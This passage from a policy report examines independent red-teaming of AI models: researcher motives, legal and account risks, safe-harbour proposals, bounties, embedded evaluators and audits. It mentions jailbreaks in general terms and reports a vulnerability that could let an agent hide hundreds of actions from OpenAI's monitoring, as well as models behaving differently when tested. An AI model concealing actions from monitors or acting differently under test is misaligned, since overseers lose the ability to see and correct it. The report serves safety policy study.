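Developers also face criticism when they don't publish safety information. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's failure to publish a safety report for Grok 4 "reckless", and Google faced months of criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cases don't show whether publishing nothing harms a developer more than admitting a failure. Criticism of a missing card can fade once the company publishes something, but after an admission people have a specific behaviour to remember.

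Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if the investigators hadn't needed to preserve a working relationship with OpenAI.

Safety documents published since April 2025 don't show a general retreat from disclosure at the companies in these cases, though Fortune that month described Google, Meta and OpenAI as seemingly retreating on safety reporting. A retreat would be expected if candour harmed developers enough. xAI launched Grok 4 without a card but later published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. OpenAI published no safety document for GPT-4.1 but later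 wrote a card for GPT-5.5 Instant. The two OpenAI models are an imperfect comparison, because OpenAI considered GPT-5.5 Instant highly capable in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. New disclosure laws may also explain some of the 2026 documents.

Anthropic seems to have edited its passage on whistleblowing, since the wording Willison quoted differs slightly from that in the company's own copy. Both versions contain the warning to users.

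The number of cards is only a rough guide to how candid a developer is, because a developer can publish a longer card that admits fewer problems. To detect this, outsiders would have to compare what the company knew with what it published, and they can rarely see its internal results.

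## What researchers say stops them, and the protections and access proposed

Theo Browne could build SnitchBench easily because Anthropic had published an instruction he could copy. If a developer had banned him after the first run, even a very detailed system card would have helped him little. Interviews and surveys give some idea of why people test and what stops them, but they mostly reach people who decided to test anyway.

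### Why people test

In December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models fail (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included people who worked at Microsoft or Google, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

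Most of them tested models mainly out of interest and in their own time. One described getting trapped for an hour or two in something he hadn't really meant to try. Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. This enjoyment effectively lowers *c*, the cost of the search, because the tester gets it whether or not the model fails. A reassuring card should therefore deter a hobbyist less than a researcher who needs a publishable result.

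Interviewees also mentioned outside rewards. One wanted to be hired to do this work, and another had posted a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw. Many worried about harm. One didn't want Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or anyone else to believe that Altman had AI under control, because "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". This interviewee comes closest to the publisher whose reward rises with public confidence, although he was reacting to Altman's attitude rather than to a document.

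Inie and colleagues don't list developers' safety documents among testers' motives. But OpenAI didn't publish its GPT-4 system card until March 2023, so these testers had less to read than testers do now.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews, mostly from the second half of 2023, and observations of three public red-teaming events. The researchers work for Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, and found their first interviewees through their own contacts. More of these interviewees dealt with AI testing professionally. An academic they call Emma had tested models for several companies and said that the work improved her skills each time, but that she didn't depend on the fees. A human rights specialist used red teaming to collect evidence for her assessments of technology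 companies. At one event, a student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. She already knew what a good answer would contain, so her *c* was close to zero.

Neither interview study set out to measure how system cards affect testing. But practitioners said that testers who know how a model works have a better sense of where to look, though they may also become complacent and concentrate on known kinds of failure. A detailed card could have both effects. Similarly, in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, summaries of an earlier audit helped an AI agent find some hidden behaviours but led it to miss others.

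Confidentiality can also stop information from reaching the developer. Some contracted testers told Singh and colleagues that they had avoided raising a safety issue with the company that hired them. They feared that if they did, writing about the issue later would breach their non-disclosure agreement.

### Lawsuits and lost accounts

Most evidence on legal risk comes from software security. *Research Threats*, an online list of legal action against security researchers, includes the case of a programmer who found a vulnerability while analysing software for a customer. A court fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access and spying on data. In another case, a US city dealing with a ransomware gang sought a restraining order against a researcher and made four claims against him, including invasion of privacy and negligence.

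Such cases show that *L*, the expected penalty for testing, isn't zero, but they can't show how many people it deters. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues similarly call the well-known examples "inherently anecdotal".

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked people who hunt for software bugs about safe harbours. Sixteen interviewees said that bounties without one are risky, and six of them wouldn't consider taking part. Eight remembered legal action against hunters. But five didn't think a safe harbour was essential. Their reasons included that local law already protected them and that legal threats were rare. Hunters ranked legal threats second from last among the challenges they faced.

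These answers are easier to reconcile if many bug hunters already work under a safe harbour, a programme's promise not to sue them. Hunters who join only such programmes have little reason to rank lawsuits among their main problems. Independent AI researchers often work outside any programme, so the low ranking may not apply to them. Akgul and colleagues also couldn't interview people whom legal risk had already driven out of bug hunting or kept from starting.

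Legal risk can also affect what researchers do after they find a flaw. According to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, some report through intermediaries and others don't publish at all. Some risks have fallen, but researchers quoted in Lawfare aren't sure the improvements will last, because many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

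For AI, the most direct account is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues based it on informal discussions among themselves and others who test AI systems, not on a survey. They warn that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who chose not to do safety research, lacked access or feared legal liability. The sample therefore probably understates deterrence, though the participants, who want better protection, may also remember bad experiences more readily.

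They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. He lost what he had paid for each suspended account, which soon added up to hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

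When a researcher loses an account, the disruption to other projects may do more harm than the lost subscription. Researchers often need the same account for other work, so one risky test can put a year of unrelated work in danger. Longpre and colleagues say that many researchers wait until someone else has tried a kind of test, then stay close to what that person did. The first person to test a new area therefore takes the risk alone, though the test is especially valuable to others because it shows them what the developer will tolerate.

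Fear of suspension also affects what researchers test. They may choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or text over images and tool use. This diversion is caused by *L*, not by anything in a system card. If a card reported good results on image safety, readers could mistakenly conclude that those results had driven testers away from images, when the developer's enforcement had done so.

Longpre and colleagues found that most outside testing at the time focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Researchers could download Llama and test it on their own computers without being suspended. OpenAI's models were popular and powerful, and enforcement was often lax. Testing Llama therefore had a low *L*, while testing OpenAI's models had a high *b*, the gain from a finding, and a tolerable *L*.

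The number of researchers who give up entirely is harder to establish. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report on social media research, in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many continued, but the report suggests that a company can deter many researchers without suing most of them.

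### What the terms allowed

Developers forbid certain uses of their models in usage policies, and their terms of service let them close the accounts of users who break those policies or take legal action against them. Anyone who wants to check a system card may have to break these policies. For example, the obvious way to test a claim that a model refuses to produce hate speech is to ask it for hate speech, which the usage policy probably forbids.

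In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but these had mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI widened its own to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though the researchers still found the scope somewhat unclear. Cohere allowed attacks on its models for testing, provided the tester reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the attack responsibly. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible process for appealing against enforcement.

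Those terms are now more than two years old. An independent researcher can't tell from the jailbreak bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2026 whether she is allowed to run the same prompts from an ordinary account and publish the results.

A researcher therefore has to read the current terms for every model she wants to test, and check them again if the study takes months. This adds to *c* even if the terms turn out to cover her work. OpenAI's change also shows that a developer can widen its protection quickly, and it could presumably narrow it just as quickly. A researcher planning a long project therefore needs a commitment that covers work begun under the old terms.

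### A legal safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the developer's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets the rules for testing a system and reporting flaws. The safe harbour would cover research on any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, not just security research.

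The protection would depend on a researcher's conduct, so anyone could qualify, with or without a university post. Researchers would have to stay within the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. A researcher who came across private data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

In return, the developer would waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research. It would also treat the work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and bring no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted material. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

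Under the proposal, the developer couldn't be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so a researcher who embarrassed either company depended on its goodwill. The proposal would instead require her to be able to justify her actions in court afterwards. For that, she would need records of what she did, but most of the testers Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised system for tracking their prompts or the models' answers.

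The safe harbour wouldn't protect someone who deliberately made an image generator produce illegal images, because a company can't waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance or create separate protections for such tests. They cite a 2022 US Department of Justice policy that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. A government can issue or withdraw such a policy more easily than it can pass or repeal a law.

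The researcher would normally have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This delay can remove much of *b*. If testing takes a month and the developer replaces the model after four months, she can publish the details only about when that happens. Her finding keeps most of its value only if the next version has the same flaw.

For many AI testers, the legal commitment may also address the less likely part of *L*, since legal action seems rarer than account suspension. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions by four AI developers, but their examples of legal threats against researchers come mainly from security and social media. AI companies have shown some interest in similar legal arguments, though. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model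 amounted to hacking.

### A technical safe harbour

The second commitment is a technical safe harbour, under which the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of researchers who follow the rules. This is harder to carry out, because malicious users and good-faith testers may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell the two groups apart.

In the first, the developer lets trusted outside organisations, such as universities, decide who gets research access. Each organisation gets its own keys to the model, approves its own researchers and takes responsibility for misuse of the model through those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. For AI, Longpre and colleagues suggest that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which shares computing resources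 with researchers, could help choose the organisations.

The second relies on registration and appeals. Before she starts, the researcher submits a form with her name, institution, account key, topics and timetable, including any sensitive topics that break the usage policy. If the developer's systems later flag her account, the process works like this:

1. The developer looks for a registration form. If there isn't one, it can suspend the account.
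2. If there is one, it checks whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether her prompts fit her stated topics and timetable, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
3. If she passes these checks but the developer is still worried, it can suspend her account and must give the reason to her institution or supervisor.
4. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

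This arrangement would suit a university team planning a large study, but it would do less for the hobbyists in Inie and colleagues' interviews, some of whom had no research institution behind them. Filling in the form would take longer than a 15-minute attack. The anonymous tester who broke Grok 4's safeguards in two days in July 2025 would have had to give a name. A developer could help such people with a simpler rule, such as giving them a warning before any suspension and a quick way to explain their prompts.

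Registration also gives the developer advance notice, which it could use to fix a weakness or publish it first. Either would lower the researcher's *b*. If an outside body held the forms and opened them only after an account was flagged, the developer would learn less in advance. That body could later publish how many registered studies found nothing, which would help fill in the missing null results that make outside testing hard to count.

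### Why a card needs permission to go with it

Suppose a researcher has a 15% chance of finding a failure worth $20,000 to her, so her expected gain before costs is $3,000. Designing and running the tests would cost her $2,000. The developer then publishes its test code with the system card, which cuts her cost to $500. Assume her chance of finding a failure stays the same because she extends the code to new conditions.

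The prompts in the code ask for dangerous information. From an ordinary account, she thinks they carry a 30% risk of a ban that would cost her $10,000 in other work, so *L* is $3,000. With a technical safe harbour, the risk falls to 2% and *L* to $200. Her expected profit from testing would be:

| | Developer publishes no code | Developer publishes its code |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | −$2,000 | −$500 |
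| Technical safe harbour | $800 | $2,300 |

Without a safe harbour, she doesn't test even if the code is public, so publishing it is worth nothing to her. With a safe harbour, public code raises her profit by $1,500, from $800 to $2,300. The safe harbour is therefore also worth more to her when the code is public.

A bold claim in a card might raise the value of a refutation from $20,000 to $30,000, but her expected gain would rise only to $4,500. Without the code or a safe harbour, she would still expect to lose $500. Readers might then take the absence of outside refutations as support for the claim, when researchers couldn't afford to test it.

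The example depends on *L* being large. If enforcement is lax and she expects to lose only $500, she would make $500 without the code and $2,000 with it. A detailed card is then useful even without formal protection, which may be why Browne could do so much with Anthropic's card. But Browne was testing whether models report crimes. Someone checking a card's claims about biological weapons would have to send prompts that look much more alarming.

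### Misuse, screening and favouritism

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not exploit a safe harbour by posing as researchers, because it protects only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. A criminal who keeps a working jailbreak to himself, for example, would not be protected. This argument is convincing for the legal safe harbour, since a court can examine what someone did before deciding whether he qualifies.

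The argument is less convincing for the technical protection, because the developer has to decide whether to suspend someone who may still be extracting dangerous information. The registration scheme deals with this by letting the developer suspend first and explain afterwards, but this can harm honest researchers. If a researcher has one month free for a project and her appeal takes 30 days, she loses the project even if she wins the appeal.

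Developers may also object to the work of checking who is a genuine researcher. Letting universities decide would shift much of that work to them. Registration also limits the work, because the developer has to examine only the flagged accounts with a form on file and can treat other flagged accounts as it does now. The workload therefore depends mainly on how many researchers register, not on the much larger number of people who break the rules. False registrations would add to it, but checking registrants' institutional email addresses would catch many of them.

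A third problem is that developers can choose their critics. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Some applicants never heard back. An admitted researcher may also worry about renewal, so her *L* includes losing future access if her paper is too harsh. Researchers outside the programme compete with people who have better tools, which lowers their chance of publishing first.

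Delegation solves this only if developers don't control the list of partners. Longpre and colleagues admit that a company could otherwise approve a few friendly institutions and leave out the critical ones. They propose that companies unwilling to share the decision publish their selection criteria, set a deadline for replies and give a reason for every refusal. These companies would still decide, but outsiders could see if they kept rejecting their critics.

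Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-offs need more empirical study. A developer could supply evidence by running a technical safe harbour for six months and reporting how many registered accounts it flagged, how many of those belonged to impostors, and what failures researchers found using the rest.

### How much a tester can see

Permission to test doesn't give a researcher anything more to look at. Singh and colleagues distinguish between testers who have only public access and those who also see some or all of a developer's private information. For AI models, it helps to divide access further:

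| Access | What a tester can do | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Send prompts and read the answers | Harmful or false answers, bias, and jailbreaks that work on the live product |
| Research interface | Use a fixed version, see the probabilities behind its answers, and compare it with versions without safety training | Rare failures, fixes that don't last, and abilities that safeguards hide |
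| Internal records | Read logs, training data and unpublished test results | Incidents the developer hasn't reported, and bad results missing from a card |
| Model weights | Run, inspect and retrain the model | Safeguards that retraining removes, and hidden behaviour that leaves traces inside the model |

With an ordinary account, a researcher sees the product as its users do, so her findings matter to many people and *b* is high. But she often can't explain them. As Longpre and colleagues point out, when a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, she can't tell whether a filter blocked the prompt, the model refused or the user interface cut off the answer. The developer may also change the model during her study.

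A research interface would solve several of these problems. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers often need the model's internal scores for possible next words, versions from before and after safety training, and continued access to a model that doesn't change. The scores can greatly reduce the number of requests a researcher has to send. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, those answers nearly always start with "Sure", and its refusals never do. A single request that shows the probability of "Sure" gives a good estimate of the failure rate. Someone who sees only the answers would need about 150 attempts, as they would to check a fix. Sending fewer dangerous requests also lowers the risk of a ban. The method works less well with models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

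Longpre and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for such an interface, with an independent third party reviewing requests to use it. They also cite a 2022 proposal from Stanford for a review board to handle requests for deeper access. Both proposals would give outsiders a role in deciding which researchers could see more than the public.

Researchers can check some claims only with the developer's internal records. If a card reports three clean tests, they can't tell from an ordinary account or the weights whether the developer ran ten and left out the bad ones. Records also cover systems that the public can't use, such as the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack. However, the inquiry into that attack showed that such checks depend heavily on which records the developer selects.

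A researcher who has a model's weights doesn't need the developer's permission for each test, and no one can suspend her account over a prompt. She can also retrain the model to see what a malicious user could make it do. Longpre and colleagues cite *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (Casper et al., 2024) for the view that rigorous work needs this kind of deep access. But the weights don't include the filters and account monitoring around a hosted product, so a failure she finds in her own copy may not occur in the product. A licence can also impose conditions, as Llama 2's did by ending a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

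According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers want to test systems with millions of users, where failures are most urgent, but the companies that run these systems rarely give them deep access. Researchers can study an open-weight model much more thoroughly, with a lower *c* and *L*, but *b* is also lower if fewer people use it.

More recently, developers have widened access mainly for people they select, such as OpenAI's contracted evaluators. Some companies also give outside researchers free credits. These reduce *c* by making ordinary use cheaper, but they neither let a researcher see more nor protect her account.

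The usefulness of a system card depends on the reader's access to the model. A detailed description of how safety training changed a model is useful to someone who can compare the versions before and after, but someone with an ordinary account cannot check it. A list of prompts and failure rates from the live product would be more useful to that person. A developer that gives outsiders only ordinary accounts could therefore encourage more testing by publishing claims they can check with those accounts.

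### One report for several developers

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a researcher may have to report the same failure to several companies. Each has its own contact address, rules and view of acceptable testing. If she tests five companies' models, and each company independently has a 5% chance of suspending her account, she has about a 23% chance of at least one suspension. A failure that affects more people may therefore be riskier to report, even though the report is more valuable.

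In the first months after ChatGPT's release, testers informally shared what they found on social media. Inie and colleagues describe a few very active users whose collections of jailbreaks became a resource for other testers and for developers. Posting was quick and gave finders public credit, but attackers could read the posts too, and much of the knowledge remained scattered across screenshots.

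The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance maintains a public database of AI vulnerabilities and incidents, which helps testers see what others have already found. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, has argued that two norms from software security should eventually apply to reports of AI misalignment: giving developers time to respond before publication, and not retaliating against people who report in good faith.

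A shared channel could combine these ideas. The researcher would send one confidential report to a coordinator, which would confirm the failure, pass it to every affected developer and set one publication date. This would lower *c*, because she would write one report instead of five. A recorded submission date could protect *b* by proving she was first, even if another tester published before the agreed date. The coordinator could also withhold her name from the developers until publication, which would reduce *L*. Some security researchers already use intermediaries for this reason.

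Hiding a researcher's name gives her little protection if a developer can still search its logs for the prompts she reported and close the account that sent them. The channel would therefore work better if developers also agreed to a common technical safe harbour, so that a report made under its rules protected her accounts with every participating company.

The coordinator would also need a fixed deadline, so that the slowest developer doesn't control when the researcher can publish. After the deadline, the coordinator could name the affected models and describe the failure in general terms, but withhold the working prompt until the remaining fixes are ready. The researcher would get credit on time, and users would know which products to be careful with.

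## Paid testing, audits and disclosure laws: who may publish what

A coordinator with a fixed deadline would stop developers from delaying publication indefinitely. In most paid testing, however, the developer chooses the testers, often pays them, and decides whether their findings become public. In autumn 2026 a few evaluators gained the right to publish without the developer's approval, and some laws now require developers to publish certain information.

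### Bounties: money in place of a publication

In July 2026 OpenAI turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI decides who takes part. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge, and may pay smaller sums for partial success. The programme began with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI tells participants when the models in scope change. In the previous round, on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

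Anthropic also selects participants by application. It gives them a set of harmful biological questions and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, and it alone decides what counts. Participants may not reveal the questions, how the safeguards work or anything about the models they test, but Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, with no time limit.

Anthropic's top bounty has risen from $15,000 in its 2024 round to $25,000 in its 2025 round and is now $35,000. Whether that compensates a researcher for giving up a publication depends on what else she might find. Suppose a month of testing gives her a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and a 20% chance of finding a narrower failure instead. If publishing the first would be worth $30,000 to her and the second $8,000, the month has an expected value of $2,200. A $50,000 bounty for the universal jailbreak alone has an expected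 value of $1,000, so she would do better by publishing unless the bounty program also paid an average of at least $6,000 for narrower failures. A hobbyist who doesn't need publications may still prefer the bounty.

Developers have good reason to require secrecy about a working universal jailbreak for biological questions, which is among the most dangerous things a tester could publish. That reason is weaker once the developer has fixed the problem, although the same technique might still work on another company's model. A developer could let the tester announce that she succeeded, and on which model, while keeping the method secret.

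Security researchers have complained about such agreements for years. TechTarget reported that OpenAI's first bounty, which covered ordinary security flaws, forbade participants from publishing what they submitted. Such terms deprive finders of credit and let companies fix flaws without telling the public. OpenAI now offers to credit people who report security flaws, by name or alias, in advisories that it writes and publishes. Offering the same credit for jailbreaks would restore some of *b*, the gain from a finding, without revealing how the jailbreaks work.

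Developers publish some bounty results. Anthropic gave 183 active participants ten forbidden questions to test an earlier safeguard, and later described the outcome. According to SC Media, the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 model reports a public bounty in which participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreaks, but two jailbreaks that worked only for specific tasks.

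These figures include a count of failed attempts, which outside testing usually lacks. One hundred attempts an hour is one every 36 seconds, so most were probably automated or very brief, and 1,000 hours is only about six months of work for one person. A reader who sees only the number of attempts will overestimate how thoroughly people searched. The developer also chooses which bounties to report, so it could leave a round that went badly out of a card.

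### How a bounty's scope steers testers

OpenAI's public safety bounty covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can take specific steps to fix them. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems. For ordinary security flaws, OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. If a tester could win either top reward, they would need to be about 23 times more likely to find the safety problem than the security flaw for the expected payouts to be equal.

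This is still more than OpenAI offered in 2024, when its bounty terms included no payment for reporting problems with a model's behaviour, apart from occasional rewards for academic papers.

A bounty can divert testers even if they never read a system card. Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of finding an agent failure that pays $5,000, and a 30% chance of finding a political persuasion failure that she could publish but that is worth $1,000 to her. She chooses to test agents because the expected value is $500, compared with $300 for persuasion. If many testers reason the same way, the developer decides which failures the public hears about when it sets the bounty's scope, and the agent failures may stay confidential as well.

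A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticises the bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as too narrow. Google, for example, pays up to $20,000 for problems such as AI systems taking rogue actions with clear security consequences, but nothing for jailbreaks. The post also objects to OpenAI's rule that an attack on an agent must work at least half the time. An attack that works 30% of the time earns nothing, even though ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. The rule does make reports quicker to confirm, which matters when a company receives many of them.

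When the post appeared, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and its recent payouts averaged $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust. But too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be strict to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects. The post recommends publishing real examples of both, lowering the bar for entry, and studying whether safety bounties make any difference.

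In July, OpenAI addressed two of the complaints by doubling the biology reward and ending the three-month limit. Participants still need OpenAI's approval to join and still have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI refuses to pay for harmful answers in general, and the post quotes its reason, that such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

A researcher can avoid these terms by going public without joining a bounty, but she may have trouble convincing anyone. After one researcher publicly claimed to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek. Readers can't settle such a dispute without seeing the examples, and publishing them might be dangerous. An outside evaluator that both sides trust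 could review them privately.

### Evaluators who need permission, and evaluators who don't

Developers usually choose outside red teamers for their expertise in the risks they want tested, then summarise the results in a system card. Staufer and colleagues' scoring showed that evaluation reports seldom include the reasons for choosing particular testers.

If the developer can also block a report, readers have to work out what a missing report means. Suppose reviews find a serious problem 30% of the time, the developer blocks half of those reports, and one in ten favourable reports goes unpublished for innocent reasons. If the developer announced a review and no report follows, the probability of a serious problem is 68%. If readers don't know whether a review took place, and think only one model in five gets one, the probability is 32%, barely above the initial 30%. A developer that announces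 every review at the outset therefore gives up much of the benefit of a veto.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, arrive too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if developers accept the argument. The Hugging Face example still supports the argument, because no outsider could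 have tested the model mainly responsible.

Anthropic wants independent evaluators to see the safety information that it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to release, and to publish their evidence and conclusions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR this access.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access that Anthropic has set up for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and may publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools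 as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports. It may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

OpenAI had run a smaller pilot before the September pledges, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a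 broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what was redacted. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners doing valuable investigations, but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling a different promise, the voluntary White House accord under which several developers agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and hopes OpenAI will move from this first phase to the fuller version.

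| | Who pays the tester | Access | Scope | What stays confidential | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | OpenAI, for success | Current model with its safeguards | One biosafety challenge | Prompts, answers and findings | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Anthropic, for success | Free copy of the current model and its safeguards | A set of biological questions | Questions, methods and details of safeguards | Anthropic |
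| OpenAI's summer pilot | Unclear | Internal code, documents and some staff | The monitoring system | The full report and OpenAI's redactions | Both sides agreed on a summary |
| Anthropic's lowest level | Unclear | Limited | Narrow reviews | Whatever Anthropic doesn't release | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, if the plan for nonprofits holds | Close to an employee's | Models, incidents and safety practices | Narrow categories of information | METR |

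The entry on METR's funding is based on Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which reported in early October that Anthropic was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it chose as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess. An evaluator with such business could lose far more than its fee by publishing a harsh report, even if its contract lets it publish freely.

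Embedded evaluators rarely publish something an independent researcher could have published herself, because they mostly study things she can't access, such as OpenAI's internal monitoring. Their reports can help her if they mention behaviour that she can look for in the public model. But an evaluator who sees a model months before release will also find some failures that she would otherwise have found first. If the evaluator publishes a summary without the evidence, it may make her own report of the same failure less novel without giving her anything to build on.

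### Audits, and how to pay for them

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public information alone can't justify trust in the most advanced AI systems. Many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and published results rarely show whether the developer softened or withheld bad ones. The paper therefore proposes that auditors inspect confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

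It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify:

1. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
2. AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
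3. AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted, but isn't yet feasible.
4. AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The public might learn little even from a thorough audit. Under the proposal, boards, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. Those readers would then be trusting the auditor instead of the developer. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and create a body to audit the auditors. Staff from METR and Apollo Research, which could get work from such a system, contributed to the paper.

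A credible audit would deter independent testing more than a system card does. If a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of a biological failure, and an audit that would have caught it 90% of the time finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 4%. That would be a sensible reason to test something else, provided the audit still applies. Developers change their models constantly, so the paper proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. A list of lapsed findings would show outside testers where they can no longer rely on the audit.

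Auditors' pay also affects how hard they look for failures. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a market of private regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies. In the model, AI companies race one another and choose whether to take safety precautions, which slow them down. The government decides how to reward the private regulators, who choose whether to invest in better ways to detect unsafe behaviour.

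Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch can fail, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how much effort a regulator makes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a thorough regulator pays 2 more for its methods than a lax one, and that each catch earns 10. The thorough regulator's companies know it is thorough and behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 2. The lax regulator's companies behave unsafely and it catches a fifth of them, earning an average of 2 per company, so regulators do better by being lax.

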